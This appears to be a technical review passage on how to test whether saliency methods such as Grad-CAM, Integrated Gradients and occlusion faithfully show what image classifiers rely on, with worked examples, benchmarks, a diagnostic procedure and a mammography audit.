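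### The grid pointing game and DiFull

Rao and colleagues took their grid of four photographs from an earlier test, the grid pointing game. The game's score is the share of positive saliency that lies in the photograph whose class the map explains, so a uniform map scores 0.25. However, an ordinary CNN combines evidence from the whole grid, so the other three photographs may also contribute to that class's logit. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of the second dog affected the logit for the first dog's breed, so a map that marked both dogs may have been correct.

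Rao and colleagues removed this doubt with a version called DiFull ("fully disconnected"), in which the network processes each photograph separately and computes each class's logit from one photograph alone. In a longer study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and Schiele contrasted this design with blanking out pixels, which leaves a patch whose shape can still influence the network.

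They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A method that just looks for features of the class will mark both corners, although only one can affect the logit being explained. Grad-CAM marked both. RISE also scored poorly, because its random masks often cover parts of several photographs at once and it credits every pixel that a mask leaves visible.

The two tests favour different methods. At the level of the input pixels, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did badly in the grid pointing game, where their saliency was nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. They were almost perfect on DiFull, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero and these methods therefore cannot mark one. Guided backpropagation passes DiFull for this reason, even though its maps barely change when the network's trained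 weights are randomized. DiFull checks only whether a method marks disconnected photographs, not whether the saliency inside the right photograph is in the right place.

Part of Grad-CAM's advantage in the grid pointing game also came from the layer it explains. Integrated Gradients did about as well when Rao and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. On a VGG-11, its pixel-level maps beat Grad-CAM after heavy blurring. The longer study found the same trends in deeper networks such as ResNet-152. LRP could outperform all the other methods there, but only with carefully chosen rules for each kind of layer.

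### Cues that a network has to use

To show that a method marks the right region, we need a network that must use that region. Putting a cue in the training images isn't enough, because the network may ignore it. BAM, Yang and Kim's 2019 benchmark, combines objects from some photographs with backgrounds from others. Zhou, Booth and colleagues argued in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that a network trained to classify the backgrounds could ignore an object even if it always appeared with the same background. They tested a similar dataset in which the background always matched the animal (dog or bird). A network trained on it could classify accurately from either the animal or the background alone, so a correct map wouldn't necessarily mark only the background.

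Zhou and colleagues made the original content of images useless for predicting their labels. In a two-class task, they kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then added a cue that depended on the new label. A model that doesn't use the cue has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of $r$ and $1-r$. With $r=0.5$, the labels are random and only the cue predicts them, so the chance that such a model gets at least 95% of 200 test images right is less than one in $10^{43}$.

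The photographs showed pairs of easily confused birds, such as two species of tern. The cue was a watermark or a change in blur, brightness, hue or pixel noise, always confined to a known region. Of 100 ResNet-34s, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. The researchers measured what share of each map's absolute saliency fell in the known region, which would ideally be close to 100%. None of the five methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image on average, or about 3.3 times as much saliency per pixel inside the region as outside.

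Some of the saliency outside the region may be correct. High accuracy shows that other pixels rarely change the predicted class, but they may still shift the logit, and a faithful map of the logit would then mark them. It is more worrying that most methods' scores didn't reliably rise as the network became more accurate during training, even though it must have been relying more on the cue.

Methods also tended to detect a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. If only one class has a watermark, its absence is evidence for the other class, so a faithful map should mark the empty place where it would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted that place as part of the known region for both classes. Few viewers would recognise a map that marks an empty place as right, even when the correct prediction depends on what is missing.

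### Varying how much the network needs the cue

Raising $r$ makes the bird itself more useful, so reliance on the cue can fall. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to calculate how far. If a classifier is perfectly accurate with the cue, accuracy is 0.5 with neither source of information, 1 with the cue alone, 1 with both and at most $r$ with the bird alone. The cue's share of the total Shapley value is then at least

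$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\big]}{1-0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

With $r=0.7$, for example, the cue should get at least 80% of the credit. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell clearly as $r$ rose. The other cues showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the share of training images with a cue. The cue was a block in a different colour for each class, added to between 0% and 100% of the images in steps of ten percentage points. As the share rose, the networks did worse on images without blocks, which suggests that they relied less on the real content. A good saliency method should then give that content lower scores.

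The paper tests methods that score named concepts such as "smiling" rather than pixels. Its own method finds the patches that match a concept, hides them and records the change in the predicted probability. The average size of these scores fell as the networks relied less on real content, with correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. TCAV, an older method that measures the output's sensitivity to a concept inside the network, had correlations of 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper is inconsistent about whether it correlated the scores with accuracy on clean images or with the difference in accuracy between clean images and images with blocks. The test also doesn't measure whether a method can find the block. The results support measuring reliance by changing the image, but they provide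 little evidence about Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients.

### Scenes with known parts

In generated scenes, the evaluator can also control how the evidence combines. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) built the SMERF benchmark from black 64-by-64-pixel images. Each could contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all white and in random positions. They trained networks on seven rules and checked accuracy separately for each combination of objects to see whether the network had learned the intended rule.

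Two of the rules depended on a single object, and the other five on several. In one of the complex rules, the letter decides the class unless the small box is present, in which case the large box decides it:

| Objects in the image | Class | Map should mark | Map should not mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and large box | 1 | Letter | Large box |
| B and small box | 0 | Small box | Letter |
| B and both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | Letter |

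Kim and colleagues counted a map as successful if more than half of its saliency was on the relevant objects. With the single-object rules, most methods met this standard on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Scores fell as more irrelevant objects appeared, even when the rule stayed the same.

Every method did worse on the complex rules. Only a variant of LRP succeeded on every combination of objects, and only for one rule. Integrated Gradients was among the best methods, but its maps highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule. They showed where the objects were, as an edge detector would on a black background, so a viewer could not work out the rule from them.

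Performance fell further when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Even for the simple rules, the share of saliency on the relevant objects was far below one half for each method's worst combination of objects. Kim and colleagues therefore regard SMERF's results as a rough upper limit on how well a method will do on real tasks.

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark of Arras and colleagues uses more realistic, three-dimensional scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders. If a question is about one sphere, that sphere is the expected evidence, but the network may also need to look at other objects to work out which sphere is meant. The 15% of LRP's saliency that fell outside the right object, on average, is therefore not necessarily wrong. FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds, allows a more direct check because the evaluator can redraw a bird without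 its beak or wings and see how the class score changes. This measures the effect of each part without leaving a grey patch in the image, but it only works for networks trained to recognise these drawn birds.

### Cues that the user does not know about

In all of these tests, the evaluator knows where to look. People who use saliency maps to debug a classifier usually don't know which cue to look for, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this case with hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class. For the comparison networks, the figure had to be below 10%.

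The four saliency methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and computed the maps for the right class on images that contained the cue. They were worse at revealing background blur. They also falsely marked cues that the comparison networks didn't use. A likely reason is that a tag has sharp edges, which some of these methods tend to mark anyway. On images without the cue, the maps did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of network.

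Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to decide whether a dog breed classifier was fit for use. Participants who had not been warned about a possible cue did not detect the classifier's reliance on it with any of the explanations. Among those who had been warned, SmoothGrad maps didn't help, and TCAV, the only explanation that did, helped only with visible cues.

A saliency map can hardly mark a feature that isn't in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square on every training photograph of a sheep and none on the cows, then tested the network on a sheep without a square. The network predicted "cow", and Grad-CAM marked the sheep. The missing square had caused the error, but the map didn't show this. The prediction was wrong here, but the missing square would also have led the network to classify a photograph of a cow correctly.

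Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps do contain information about unknown cues, even if people can't see it. They trained 200 networks on simple images of shapes, 100 with a planted cue and 100 without. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single saliency map which kind of network had produced it, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on maps from the other 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

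| Planted cue | All images | Cue's class, cue present | Cue's class, cue absent | Other classes, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 79.9% | 90.2% | 83.7% | 59.0% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 95.8% | 90.1% | 68.9% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

The second classifier did well even on images of the cue's class that lacked the cue, so the maps for those images must have differed between the two kinds of network. However, the classifier had learned from 140 networks labeled by type, while an engineer with one suspect network has nothing to compare it with.

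Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in one of Adebayo and colleagues' measurements, the SSIM between the maps of the two kinds of network on images without the cue. They invented an ideal method that always marks the right evidence and a useless one that returns noise. The SSIM was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the useless one, so a high SSIM doesn't prove that a method has missed the cue. The user study did not depend on SSIM, so this weakness doesn't affect its result.

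### From planted cues to natural backgrounds

A method that finds a watermark may still miss a snowy background. Planted cues are often small, high-contrast and in one place, and in the strictest tests nothing else in the image predicts the class. Snow covers much of the picture, has few edges and appears with an animal that also helps predict the class.

Suppose half of a method's saliency reflects what the model relies on and the other half follows the edges in the image. The table shows this invented method applied to two models that each rely entirely on a background cue.

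| Invented example | Watermark | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image | 3% | 70% |
| Share of the model's reliance | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the edges | 40% | 5% |
| Share of the saliency | 70% | 52.5% |
| Saliency per pixel, compared with a uniform map | 23 times | 0.75 times |

The method's fault would make it look excellent in a watermark test but would mislead someone viewing its map of the snow photograph. The animal would be about twice as bright per pixel as the snow, so the viewer would conclude that the model had recognised the animal.

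The published results are consistent with this. Adebayo and colleagues found blur harder to detect than tags, Cardozo and colleagues found the lowest accuracy for noise over the whole image, and SHAP's success in the bird test depended strongly on the type of cue. None of these cues is a natural background, so the size of the drop for snow or water remains uncertain.

Failing one of these tests is stronger evidence than passing one. If a method marks pixels that cannot affect the output, then its marking a region doesn't prove that the model used that region, however well the method does on other images. An artificial test can therefore disprove a general claim about a method but can't prove one. The models in these tests are also often simpler than real ones, so it is hard to argue that a method failed only because the task was too difficult.

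Grad-CAM makes this error because it uses a single weight per feature map, which is wrong when later layers treat positions differently, as the dense layers of a VGG do. The single weight is exact for the last layer of an ordinary ResNet, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. DiFull created the error in its ResNets by giving each photograph a separate output. In an unmodified ResNet, the second copy of the class would have contributed to the logit, and Grad-CAM would have been right to mark it. These two tests are therefore a strong reason to distrust Grad-CAM on a VGG, but a much weaker one on a ResNet.

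Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model. The evaluator trains models that are guaranteed to use certain features and checks that the planned saliency method highlights them. If the doubt is about natural backgrounds, the planted cue should resemble the suspected one. For a wolf classifier, for example, an evaluator could cut wolves and huskies out of photos, label them at random, and paste those labelled "wolf" onto snow and the rest onto grass. A network of the same design that learns this task must use the background. If its maps still highlight the animals, then a map that highlights the animal is not evidence that the real classifier doesn't use the snow.

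## How can background reliance be told apart from method error?

When the saliency map of a correctly classified image highlights the background, the evaluator has to measure how much the class score drops when the background is changed and when the object is changed. If changing the background lowers the score much more, the map is broadly right. If changing the object lowers the score and changing the background hardly affects it, the error is in the saliency method.

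### The procedure

The evaluator can take five steps:

1. Score the map against the chance level for its own image, and score a centred map and an edge map in the same way.
2. Randomise the network's weights, then swap the explained class, and check that the map changes each time.
3. Measure the class score with the image intact, without the object, without the background and without either. Repeat with a second fill, and fill in regions of the same shape elsewhere as a control.
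4. Compare the map with these measurements.
5. Repeat steps 1, 2 and 4 with a saliency method from a different family.

In the earlier invented example of a correctly classified photograph, map B puts 10% of its saliency in a box covering 20% of the image, an energy lift of −1.2 bits. Chance doesn't explain so low a score, but the image's texture might. That explanation would be more likely if an edge map also had about 10% of its total in the box.

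If the map stays almost the same when the model's weights are randomized and when the map is computed for an unrelated class, the evaluator should discard it. The model might still rely on the background, because a map that never changes can happen to highlight the region the model uses. Step 3, which doesn't use the map, is therefore still worth doing.

Suppose this map does change. On the intact image, the predicted class's logit is 8 above the next highest, so the prediction changes if this lead drops by more than 8. The table gives four invented sets of drops. The interaction is the sum of the first two drops minus the third.

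| Invented result | Drop without object | Drop without background | Drop without either | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object reliance | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Background reliance | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Redundant cues | 1 | 1 | 10 | −8 |
| Joint dependence | 9 | 9 | 10 | +8 |

Removing only the object would not distinguish background reliance from redundant cues, or object reliance from joint dependence. The next table gives the conclusions for a map that highlights the background, as in the example, and for one that highlights the object.

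| What the measurements show | Map mostly on the background | Map mostly on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Object reliance | Method error | Map agrees with the model |
| Background reliance | Map agrees with the model | Method error that hides background reliance |
| Redundant cues | Map omits the object, which is enough by itself | Map omits the background, which is enough by itself |
| Joint dependence | Map omits the object, which the prediction needs | Map omits the background, which the prediction needs |
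| Results change with the fill, or no clear drop | Undetermined | Undetermined |

If the classifier relies on the object, the object accounts for nine tenths of the total drop but gets only a tenth of the saliency. The evaluator can conclude that the map is wrong for this image, which is no reason to retrain the classifier. Such errors occur. Adebayo and colleagues compared the plain gradient's maps of their tagged dog photographs with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The SSIM was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that did not.

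When the model relies on the background, the map and the measurements both point to the background, but the map could still mark the wrong part of it, such as the trees when the model uses the snow. The evaluator can check this by filling in the highlighted part and comparing the drop in the model's score with the drop from filling in other background areas of the same shape.

Even when a saliency map correctly shows that a network relies on the background, it doesn't show whether that reliance is a fault. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this point about the COVID-19 networks that used the letters on X-rays. The maps marked the letters the same way they marked cloudy areas in the lungs. Identifying the letters as the wrong evidence required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists examine.

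### Redundant cues and joint dependence

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) give definitions that help tell background reliance from method error. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier still returns the original class when everything else is masked. It is necessary if masking it changes the class. They look for the smallest such sets, but the same tests work for a whole object. In the invented results, the object is both sufficient and necessary when the model relies on the object, and neither when it relies on the background. If either the object or the background is enough alone, the object is sufficient but not necessary. If the model needs both, the object is necessary but not sufficient.

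More than one part of an image is often enough for a classifier to produce the same label. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) describes a photograph that a ResNet-50 classified as "racket". Two small regions that included part of the racket were each sufficient for that label, with a confidence of about 0.23. A piece of the player's shorts was also sufficient, with a confidence of 0.25. A saliency map that highlighted the shorts would look wrong next to one that highlighted the racket, although either region is enough for the network to produce the label.

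The same work searched 3,923 ImageNet photographs for separate regions that each kept at least 90% of the original confidence. About 48% had two or more. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) found more than one in only about 30% of 5,000 photographs, using a coarser search on a 7 by 7 grid, so the figure depends on the search. Two sufficient regions can also be parts of the same object, so neither figure shows how often the background can replace the object.

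Two networks may combine the same object and background differently, so an evaluator should repeat step 3 for each. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, counted the smallest sets of patches that kept 90% of the confidence. A ResNet-50 trained with modern data augmentation had 11.0 sets per image, averaging 5.9 patches out of 49. Swin-T, a vision transformer, had 8.9 sets, averaging 8.0 patches. When they removed patches from these sets, Swin-T kept at least half its original confidence on 7,268 of the reduced sets per image, compared with 569 for the ResNet-50. Swin-T's confidence therefore tends to fall more gradually than the ResNet-50's when part of the evidence is removed.

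Removing pixels can also raise the score. Kelly and Chockler found a sufficient and necessary region of a washbasin photograph that gave a confidence of 0.757 by itself, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. In a photograph of a ladybug, adding a few more original pixels to a sufficient region changed the prediction to a newt. A negative drop for the background can therefore occur without measurement error, because the background can count against the predicted class.

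### When the verdict is undetermined

If the diagnosis changes with the fill, it should be reported as "undetermined". In an invented example, greying out the object lowers the lead by 9, but replacing it with generated grass lowers it by 2. The grey patch may have damaged the image, or the grass may have introduced a new cue for the class. A third fill might resolve the disagreement, but choosing whichever fill supports the map would not resolve it.

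The same verdict applies if removing the object lowers the score no more than removing a region of the same shape elsewhere, unless the background has a clear effect of its own. It also applies if the score hardly falls when both regions are removed. In that case, the fill may have left traces of the object, or the classifier may score that class highly whatever the image contains.

Intermediate results are harder to interpret. Suppose the object accounts for 30% of the total drop but gets 10% of the saliency. Saliency methods divide credit by different rules, so a faithful map need not match the measured share exactly, and there is no agreed cut-off for calling the difference an error. A known-answer test on a network of the same design can show how large the method's errors usually are. Without such a test, the evaluator can report both percentages and state that the cause is undetermined.

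Adding more faithfulness scores may not help. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three accepted measures that can rank the same two explanations differently. The first compares the explanation with the effect of small changes to the input, the second tests whether the highlighted features are enough on their own to produce the prediction, and the third tests how the prediction changes when those features are removed. A map that highlights only one of several redundant cues can do well on the second test and badly on the third, so this disagreement can be a clue that the cues are redundant.

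### Maps on the object

An evaluator who runs step 3 only on suspicious maps will miss cases where the map highlights the object but the model relies on the background, because those maps give no reason to check the model. Running step 3 on a random sample of correct predictions avoids this problem and gives an estimate of how common such cases are.

Akter and colleagues' study of brain MRI scans shows why a better-looking map is not enough. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three types of tumour, with and without an additional training term. The term rewards the network if its Grad-CAM map moves with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. It doesn't use tumour outlines, but the maps still moved towards the tumours:

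| Measure | Ordinary training | With the additional term |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pixel on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of saliency on the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Score for removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose, but one faithfulness score improved, another got worse and the third did not change. Earlier work found that a network can predict the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, including which slice of the scan is shown. The maps may therefore have moved onto the tumour while the network kept using other evidence. Akter and colleagues did not remove the tumour and the background separately, so their results cannot confirm this. The study also used only one network design, one saliency method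 and one random seed.

### Why a second method should be different

Two saliency methods can agree because they share a mistake, so agreement alone doesn't show that their maps are right. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved that one common version of LRP gives exactly the same map as multiplying the gradient by the input, in networks whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs. Those two methods always agree on such networks, so their agreement isn't evidence of what the network relies on.

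Integrated Gradients with a black reference is closely related to gradient times input, since both multiply gradients by the pixel's value. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.96 between the two methods. In one of its models, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient was −0.35.

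For the invented crow classifier from the discussion of missing pixels, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black reference both give the black crow no credit. An evaluator might wrongly take their agreement as confirmation that the classifier uses only the snow.

Occlusion is a better second method here, but it works in nearly the same way as step 3. Both can produce the same error if they use the same fill, so the occlusion map needs a different fill. Grad-CAM is another option for networks where its gradient averaging doesn't distort the map.

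Agreement between less closely related methods is stronger evidence, though still limited. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), a study of text models, concludes that two different methods with similar results are probably "similarly (un)faithful". Fresz and colleagues tested saliency methods on mosaics of several photographs and found that some of the methods failed on the same images.

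Explanation methods often disagree. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. But two methods can disagree because they measure different things, such as the effect of a tiny change and the effect of removing a region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends first checking that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, and then comparing how each represents missing features. A disagreement suggests that one of the maps is wrong only after these checks.

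### An audit of mammography classifiers

In a November 2026 audit, Jaheen applied most of these steps to a whole dataset. Dense breast tissue and many cancers both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide the cancers. Jaheen tested whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, and whether the cause lies in the images, the classifiers or the saliency methods.

The classifiers were three CNNs (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) trained to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. Jaheen explained their logits with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The main comparison used 1,345 malignant views, including 632 of dense breasts, and none came from a patient in the training set of the classifier being explained. Grad-CAM's highest point was within 5 mm of the lesion in 44% of the dense views and 58% of the others. Chance doesn't explain the difference,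 because a random point would have fallen within 5 mm of the lesion slightly more often in dense breasts.

The table shows the gaps in energy lift, in bits. A negative number means that the maps were worse in dense breasts.

| Gap between dense and other breasts | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | −0.86 | −0.62 | −1.27 |
| After adjustment for case mix | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.56 |

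The two groups differed in case mix, meaning the kinds of lesions and images they contained. In dense breasts, 58.7% of the lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8% in other breasts. Maps scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on solid lumps. Adjusting for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and similar factors therefore removed most of the score gap between the groups for Grad-CAM, all of it for Integrated Gradients and about half for occlusion.

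Jaheen then adjusted for whether the classifier was right and how confident it was, which changed each gap by only about 0.1 bits. So keeping only correct predictions probably would not have removed the problem. Adjusting for lesion visibility accounted for most of what remained.

The first of three controls that helped to separate the possible causes was a contrast map, which marks small bright spots without using a classifier. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the images alone can produce a gap. All three methods had larger unadjusted gaps than the contrast map, but after correction for the number of tests, the difference was statistically significant only for occlusion.

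The second control used networks with random weights. Their maps had no density gap with Grad-CAM on any of the three designs, or with Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-50. The gap in the trained networks' maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned. The third control was the lesion-specific reliance described earlier, which was lower in dense breasts. Together, these two results suggest that the classifiers caused part of the gap.

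There is less evidence against the saliency methods. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the highest-scoring pixels lowered the classifier's score more than removing the lowest-scoring ones. This measure of faithfulness did not differ significantly between the groups after adjustment. Occlusion still had a significant gap of −0.56 bits, but it came mostly from EfficientNet, where the gap was −1.19 bits, compared with −0.07 for the ResNet-50. When Jaheen let the effect of case mix differ between methods, occlusion's gap shrank to −0.24 bits and was no longer significant.

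These contributions overlap, so we can't add them up to 100%. A calcification may score low because it is hard to see, because the classifier hardly uses it, or because Grad-CAM's 6 mm cells are too coarse for it. Density may also affect which types of lesion radiologists find, in which case adjusting for lesion type removes part of density's real effect. When Jaheen adjusted only for factors that density cannot influence, the Grad-CAM gap was −0.51 bits.

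The audit used one collection of digitised films, and every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so it provides little evidence about screening for hidden cancers. Several analyses were exploratory, and most results came from one training seed. Jaheen measured the effect of the lesion and of small comparison regions, but not of the whole background. The results therefore explain a difference between groups but cannot show whether a particular map that highlighted areas outside the lesion was a method error.

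### Evidence from the whole dataset

Comparing many maps can reveal a background cue that nobody thought to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tags and the border padding with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the maps for one class, links each map to those most similar to it and searches the resulting network for groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added an automatic score for how clearly the groups separate, so analysts can examine the most suspicious classes first.

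A group of similar maps can also come from a method artefact, such as a tendency to mark sharp corners. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore changed the padding and confirmed that the network's output changed strongly. The search can also miss cues. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with datasets where very few images broke the link between the cue and the class. Because cues that overlap in the image, such as background texture and a colour cast, are hard to separate in pixel maps, Delzer and Bender suggest grouping maps from deeper layers.

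OSCAR tests for a cue that the evaluator already suspects. The method, described in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025), compares maps from three networks. The first is the network under test. The second, a baseline, learns the same task from data in which the suspected attribute is balanced across the classes. The third learns to predict the attribute itself.

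For each network, OSCAR divides every map into the same regions, ranks the regions by their average saliency and takes each region's median rank over the test images. It then uses linear regression to remove whatever the baseline's ranks can predict from the other two sets of ranks. The correlation between the remainders is

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}(e_{\text{test}},\, e_{\text{attribute}})$$

A high value means that the tested network and the attribute network favour the same regions more than the baseline explains. Accounting for the baseline should also reduce the influence of artefacts that affect all three networks alike, such as a bias towards the centre.

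In one experiment, Achara and colleagues tested networks that classified hair as blond or not. All but 50 of the tested network's 10,000 training photographs showed either a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond. The correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50. It fell as the researchers added exceptions, and became negative when exceptions made up 40% of the photographs. On chest X-rays, where the suspected attribute was the patient's sex, the correlation fell from about 0.9 towards zero.

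They also reduced the weight of the suspicious regions inside the network. For hair colour, the ResNet-50's accuracy on the group it classified worst rose from 20.79% to 74.8%, while shuffled versions of the same weights gave 21.14% on average. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because the procedure changes the network's calculation. But on chest X-rays, the same procedure slightly lowered the worst group's accuracy for Inception v3, from 34.62% to 33.36%.

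OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute and images that line up, such as cropped faces or registered brain scans. It therefore suits ordinary photographs poorly, since a dog may be anywhere in the picture. The three networks should also share a design. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps agreed much less across network designs than within the same design. OSCAR's result still depends on the saliency method and describes a dataset, not a single image.
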